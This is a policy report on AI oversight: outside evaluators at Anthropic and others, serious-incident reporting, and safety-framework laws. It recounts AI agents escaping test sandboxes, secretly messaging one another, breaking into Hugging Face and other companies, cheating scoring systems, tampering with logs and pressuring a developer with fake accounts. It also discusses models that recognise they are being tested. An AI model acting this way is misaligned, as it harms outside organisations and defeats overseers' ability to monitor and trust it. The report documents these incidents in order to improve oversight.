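| What the assessor can use | What the assessor can conclude | What remains hidden |
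|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether refusals and filters stop particular requests | What the model could do without them; unreleased models |
| A model before release, sometimes without safeguards | A minimum for what the model can do, early enough to affect the release | How the company trained the model and how staff use it |
| Unredacted internal reports | Whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence | Evidence the company left out or got wrong |
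| Training records, logs and transcripts | Whether the reports match what happened | Anything the company did not record or hand over |
| Staff and internal systems, continuously | Whether the company follows its own rules from day to day | Whatever staff are unwilling to discuss |

When a model refuses a request, a tester with access only to the public product can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. Testing a version without safeguards removes that doubt, which is why OpenAI gave one to SecureBio. Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently, can still distort the results.

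Internal reports let an assessor check a company's reasoning, though the company decides what goes into them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of its report with and without redactions, and other material. METR still had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

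Raw records are harder to present selectively, and just collecting them for an outsider can expose a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR discovered some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

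An outside assessor can also examine the same risk at several companies. In early 2026, METR examined the risks from misaligned AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions other than what is noted in the report.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

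Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes then examined whether "low" was right for the models Anthropic had in July.

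METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes the work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage but did neither. METR made only minor changes to the review after receiving Anthropic's comments.

They thought Anthropic's rating was probably correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

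METR therefore agreed with the rating but not with much of the case for it. If the models are safe mainly because they could not yet carry out a catastrophe, a more capable model with the same training and monitoring might be unsafe. METR's agreement, though reassuring about July's models, is little evidence that their successors will be safe.

In March, METR (2026) had also agreed with the risk rating in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It suspected that evaluation awareness had distorted Anthropic's alignment tests, and it noted minor misbehaviour that those tests had not caught. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Model 2 had no such record because Anthropic had kept it inside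 the company.

### More access, more redaction

METR next studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It received a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other internal data for the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

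Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, because details of how one company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. But the redactions also mean readers can't check how METR reached its conclusions. Much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

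METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know where they are relying on METR's judgement, though they can't assess it themselves.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that relying on outside audits is premature. She says terms such as "auditing" and "verifying" imply a mature science that doesn't exist. Financial auditors check accounts against established rules, but AI companies rarely make standardised claims that can be clearly confirmed or refuted. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Making the evidence public would let many researchers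 work on better methods.

Her argument is strongest for questions like the one METR studied in October, where experts disagree about what the evidence means. It applies less to simple facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, because an auditor can confirm those without publishing anything confidential. For harder questions, companies could give a second evaluator the same private evidence and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

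### Embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposes a plan for slowing AI development that begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have continuing, employee-like access to a developer. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

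Continuous access addresses a weakness of reviews done just before a release, when a company has strong reasons not to delay. Evaluators present during training can raise concerns while it is still easy to change course. They can also compare what staff do with what the company later publishes.

Amodei cites the supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank employees as a precedent. In the United States, federal examiners work inside the largest banks throughout the year. They are public employees with a legal right to see the banks' records, and their agencies can order changes or impose penalties. Supervision can still fail. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 even though its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses and told the bank to fix them.

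Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as the team with employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess and need enough expertise to understand how tests go wrong.

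Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions under the new terms, though it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Removing the veto improves on the terms of the October review, but the November assessment shows how much the power to redact can still matter.

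Six people can inspect only a tiny part of a large AI company's work. Anthropic's widened search for incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Six evaluators who each read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 3,200 working days, or nearly 13 years, to read them all. Anthropic had Claude review them. Embedded evaluators will need similar tools, and if they use Claude to look for misconduct by Claude, they have to consider whether it would miss or hide some of it.

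Attackers can also reach a company's secrets through its evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a digital key and used it to run public AI models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Working on Anthropic's equipment probably reduces this danger, but it also leaves evaluators' working material on machines Anthropic controls.

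In November Amodei proposed that a federal law include embedded evaluators as one of its five elements. The law could give them some of the authority that bank supervisors have but Anthropic's evaluators lack.

### Who the evaluators depend on

METR's critics doubt that it can be independent of Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges contends that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors.

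METR acknowledges that companies have also given it access to models and free usage, which it needs for its tests and research. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could make this work harder by withholding either, without asking for a change to a report.

METR's published work weakens the charge that it is too friendly. In October, METR criticised Anthropic's methods while Anthropic still held a veto, and in November it judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't demand a document, delay a training run or stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

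Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them, and events at OpenAI raised doubts about how safely employees can do so. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

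OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not give more specifics, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

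The researchers gave a different account in public posts and a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

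The accounts conflict about motive, but both could be partly true. A researcher can have permission to speak to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to share. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether that happened, because the company has not said what the information was.

The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking openly, whichever account is right. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about them had already made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. An employee who doesn't know what they are allowed to share will probably tell an evaluator less. Written rules on what staff may share and whom to ask when in doubt, agreed with the evaluator in advance, would protect both the company's secrets and the people who answer questions. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

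### Government testing

Unlike private evaluators, government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and they don't depend on AI companies for their income. But they still rely on companies to grant access voluntarily wherever the law doesn't require it.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for most of this work. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for early access to their models. CAISI reached further agreements on access before release in May 2026.

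On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that extended government testing. A draft that leaked in May would have given the government access to the most advanced models 90 days before release. Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry figures, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The final order reduced the period to about a month (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order.

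The White House's AI framework is voluntary. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. Companies may submit advanced models up to 30 days before release, and a classified threshold helps determine which models the framework covers. Keeping the threshold secret may stop attackers from learning what worries the government most, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether a company submitted every covered model.

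OpenAI's recent releases illustrate the tradeoff between giving the government 30 days and 90 days to test a model before its release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a 30-day period would have begun on 4 August, three days before the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Government testers would have had much longer than the three days Apollo Research got. OpenAI published the system card for Astra's successor 75 days after Astra's release. If the successor was released that day, a 90-day rule would have required OpenAI to give it to the government before Astra was public. A longer period gives testers more time to find problems, but at the current pace it would also delay almost every major model.

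Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has tested leading models from several companies. Its results can be more alarming than a developer's own. In one test, the testers deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the model was running without its cyber safeguards.

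XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer ones behaved better. They disagreed about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they had recognised the test. To settle this, investigators would need to know how Anthropic had trained the models and what was going on inside them, which requires deeper access than testers usually get. Repeating the same test would not be enough.

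Several of these government institutes also test models together. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and others formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, members tested AI agents in several languages for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents consistently, and did not judge whether any particular model was fit for release. Common methods would let a company show one set of results to several governments.

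### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" became the US government's official term for AI the same day, so the accord's title does not indicate how capable the models are. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord is one page long and voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

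The signatories accepted four layers of oversight, listed in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

| Layer | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Rules and safeguards for the staff who build and run the models |
| An internal checking team | Colleagues who check whether those controls work |
| An external auditor | A judgement from outside the company |
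| A board committee | Directors who can question the executives about what the others found |

Each layer can catch failures in the ones before it. Suppose staff must get a second person's approval before giving a model internet access. The checking team could look for cases where staff skipped this step, the outside auditor could test whether that team had missed any, and the committee could ask the chief executive why the problem persisted.

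The internal checking team would be new for much of the industry, since most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for internal audit. But the four layers would not be independent of one another, because the company employs the people in the first two. If it also chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor sees, one determined chief executive could weaken several layers at once. A single page leaves little room to settle such details, yet METR's experience suggests that they largely determine what an outsider can find out and tell the public.

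Supporters presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president promoted the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

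Anthropic drew criticism for saying after the signing that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei later conceded the company could have handled this better. A company that believes it can't do safety from second place has a reason to resist any voluntary check that would make it lose the lead.

The signatories left room for later "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. Bills in Congress would make some outside testing compulsory. Under the accord as it stands, a signatory could dismiss its external auditor without penalty.

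## Reporting serious incidents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. These were serious incidents, meaning events in which a model causes or nearly causes grave harm, or acts outside its authorised limits. Governments and other developers can learn from such incidents only if they hear about them, but in 2026 each company largely decided for itself what to disclose and when.

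### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, the test of hacking skill that OpenAI later used on Astra. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release. Copies of the model were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to exchange messages and then searched outside systems for the test's answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

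Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, investigators traced the attack to the company's models the next day, and OpenAI went public on 21 July. Two days from alarm to disclosure is fast, but an OpenAI team had seen signs of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, about eight weeks earlier. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were.

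OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed both misalignment and missing safeguards. The models cheated, adopted goals from one another and rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the tasks they discussed among themselves, 93% had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

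OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned. Their analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own technical report to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents involved at about 1,200. Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

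The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, the date OpenAI had set as the end of the incident. It excluded the following six days, when the agents took over OpenAI's research cluster. It also excluded the missed warnings in May, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and found three break-ins the next day. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

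In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database and gained access to several hundred rows. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In the third, a research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real. The fourth case happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August and disclosed it on 9 September.

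In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the break-ins to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It regrets relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

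All four cases, as well as those at Meta and Google, happened in tests built by one outside partner, the security company Irregular. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed this to a configuration error. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had promised a full retrospective, but the NPR reporter Huo called the company's first statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026).

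Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. According to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Irregular told the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. It had decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google says Gemini did no damage and stopped once it recognised the targets as real, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Google had notified the three companies, which most needed to act, but other developers could not learn from the case until September.

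### What the frameworks covered

Most thresholds in the companies' frameworks trigger safeguards before a model's release or large-scale use. These break-ins happened earlier, during tests to determine whether a model had reached a threshold, and the testers had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards. A company could therefore follow its framework and still have an incident of this kind.

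OpenAI's framework, unlike Anthropic's, has thresholds for cyberattacks, but they played little part in the early response. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would take the incident to its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework after completing its investigation. OpenAI also had a separate incident response plan. It has since added clearer rules to that plan on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which might have made a difference in May.

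California's SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents, but it did not cover the OpenAI hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that a mistake.

### Definitions and deadlines

A reporting system must first define an incident. A definition based on harm is easy to apply but gives little warning. If one unauthorised break-in in 100 injured someone, the authorities would receive an average of one report for every 100 break-ins, and only after the injury. A broad definition could produce too many reports to review. No regulator could read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's widened search flagged, for example.

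The table compares SB 53 as enacted in 2025, New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026, and the European Union's code of practice.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with weights, that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same categories | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
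| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
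| Later reports | None required | None required | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

Illinois has also legislated on incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

The Hugging Face case fell outside the California law's definition. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in losses, that the law treats as catastrophic. The deception category comes closest, since the agents tried to tamper with logs. But developers must report deception only if it materially raises catastrophic risk, and they are the first to judge whether it does. SB 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered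 a model acting on its own initiative in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

The European code fits these events better because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches. But the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies follow, exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's research model was never going to be put on the market. Europe may therefore have much the same gap as California.

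Even people who agree on a definition can classify the same event differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated entries, two of which cover the Meta case. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) counts the changes the model made to the other company's systems as harm to property. Under a law that required companies to report property damage, Meta's duty to report could have depended on which reading it chose.

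Reporting deadlines also depend on when the clock starts. If OpenAI discovered its incident on 19 July, it told the public two days later, sooner than New York's 72 hours, Europe's five days for a cybersecurity breach or California's usual 15 days. If the clock had started when a team first saw unauthorised activity in late May, a 15-day deadline would have expired by mid-June, more than three weeks before the models reached Hugging Face. If the clock starts only when senior managers learn of an incident, companies have a reason to pass warnings up slowly. An earlier start is less burdensome if the first report can be short and corrected later. Anthropic's change of explanation is also a good reason to require a final report, as the European code does.

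All three sets of rules require developers to report serious incidents. California also accepts reports from the public, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file one. Irregular knew about cases at several companies, but no rule in the table required it to tell a regulator. Extending the reporting requirement to testing firms would give regulators a second source when a developer does not report.

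After its own cybersecurity incidents that summer, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that called for federal disclosure obligations covering tests of frontier models. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

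To handle the volume of incidents, METR wants companies to log every case in which an agent clearly violates its developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate only the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The logs could reveal patterns across incidents.

### What aviation and nuclear power offer

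Aviation has separate reporting systems for accidents and near-misses. After an accident in the United States, the operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that can demand evidence and publishes its findings. The board investigates to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. For lesser events, NASA has run a confidential reporting service since 1976. Pilots have less reason to hide mistakes from NASA because it has no power to punish them. NASA removes names from reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

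Nuclear operators in the United States face shorter reporting deadlines than any AI developer. They must notify the regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of many lesser events, then file a written report within 60 days.

AI has no counterpart to the safety board. METR investigated OpenAI by invitation and within limits that OpenAI helped set. Anthropic has offered METR broader terms: eight weeks, extendable by agreement, transcripts from outside the incident period, and staff who may share confidential information. These terms are an improvement, but they still depend on a contract that another developer could refuse to sign.

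Serious AI incidents are harder to detect than plane crashes. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. Developers can only report the incidents they find, so a duty to report has to come with a duty to monitor. Causes are also harder to establish. Anthropic searched its training data and could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. When investigators find a faulty part in an airliner, the regulator can order the same repair on every aircraft of that type. AI developers, however, replace their models every few months, and a fix for one may not work on the next.

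### Sharing reports, and the objections

The events of July are a strong argument for sharing. OpenAI went public on 21 July, Anthropic began its review two days later and alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified the other developers before the end of the month. OpenAI's disclosure probably brought cases at three more companies to light within ten days. If Anthropic had noticed the January break-in at once and told Irregular, Irregular might have secured its later tests.

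Governments have a similar interest, because a model in one country can attack computers in another. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents that might affect them. The United States and China have taken up a similar idea for AI incidents. Sweden could detect the radiation itself, but a country whose companies had been hacked might never learn that a foreign model was responsible. It would therefore depend even more on notification.

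Developers can object that reports would reveal trade secrets, such as how they train their models. This is a reason to limit what goes into a shared report. Irregular's other customers needed to know that its tests were connected to the internet, and they could have acted on that without learning how Anthropic builds Claude. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and plans to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but only once a year, which is too slow for a fault that several companies share.

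Liability is a harder objection, because a prompt, candid report may give a victim's lawyers the evidence they need. A company's own lawyers will therefore advise it to write as little as possible. In aviation, American law bars lawyers from using the safety board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts remain available. Legislators could copy that rule for AI without excusing developers from paying for harm. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could escape the consequences of its carelessness by reporting it.

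Reports that describe unfixed flaws can also help attackers. OpenAI reported the flaw its models had exploited to the software's maker so that it could be fixed, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved. Regulators could similarly send technical details only to those who can fix the problem and share the cause and consequences more widely. They would also have to protect the full reports, since a collection of them would be an obvious target for hackers.

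## Laws that require safety frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Before then, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than criticism, but now the state can sue it. The European Union's law goes further by letting regulators judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. A bill before the US Congress would set a federal standard and let the government halt a dangerous model.

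### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties for such models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

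Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Following the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, but companies that don't sign it have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory writes a framework that covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The signatory defines in advance what level of each risk it would accept. When it releases a model, it gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory has promised not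 to go ahead. Independent outside evaluators must usually also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators. The AI Office sees the full framework, but the signatory has to publish only a summary, and only where that would help assess or reduce the risk.

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer signed.

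The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but left the 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged.

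### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their frameworks must describe their approach to capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the internal use of models, among other topics. These developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

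The law specifies which topics a framework must cover but not the level of safety it must achieve. A company could comply with a weak approach if it described it honestly and followed it. The company can also change its approach if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Companies can keep the framework the law requires separate from their better-known voluntary policy, as OpenAI does. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, two months before it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove the promise to pause. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is harder for the state to enforce, although SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

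California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The smallest company subject to the main duties earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The EU could fine that company up to $1.5 billion. For the largest developers, the California fine probably matters less than the lawsuit, which could damage their reputation and expose internal documents.

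New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California, New York is creating a dedicated office to oversee developers, and the companies it supervises will pay for it.

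### China's approval before launch

Chinese law gives the state more control over releases but concentrates on different dangers. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A national standard, in force since November 2025, sets out how companies should test for 31 risks, mostly about content, such as political subversion, discrimination and false information. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

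These rules can keep a chatbot off the market, but they do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research. A national governance framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

| | Who is covered | Whose safety standard applies | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models above 10²⁵ calculations, or that the Commission designates | The company defines acceptable risk, but regulators can find its precautions inadequate | The AI Office, and usually outside evaluators if the company signed the code | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, though it does not approve models in advance |
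| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | The company's own | The attorney general; no compulsory audit | Nobody under this law |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Largely the same as California | The company's own | A new state office and the attorney general | Nobody under this law |
| China, 2023 measures | Generative AI services offered to the public in China | The state's, mainly for content | The internet regulator | The regulator, before launch |

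### Compute thresholds as legal triggers

A compute threshold is the number of training calculations above which a rule applies to a model. A common way to estimate this number for a model is to multiply its number of weights by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

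Legislators like thresholds based on computing power because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and so know in advance which rules will apply. These thresholds also spare most small companies, which cannot afford that much computing power. A threshold based on a model's abilities would match the danger better, but developers cannot test those abilities before they train the model.

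Compute thresholds cover less over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computation. Suppose they become three times more efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress. An ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations this year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. An equally dangerous model would then fall below the American thresholds after one year and come close to falling below the European one after two. The European Commission can respond by designating models below its threshold, but in California a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

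### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees the same day. The bill grew out of a broader draft released in June, which relied on private audits and, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, gave no federal agency a veto over model releases. The July bill added a federal veto for emergencies.

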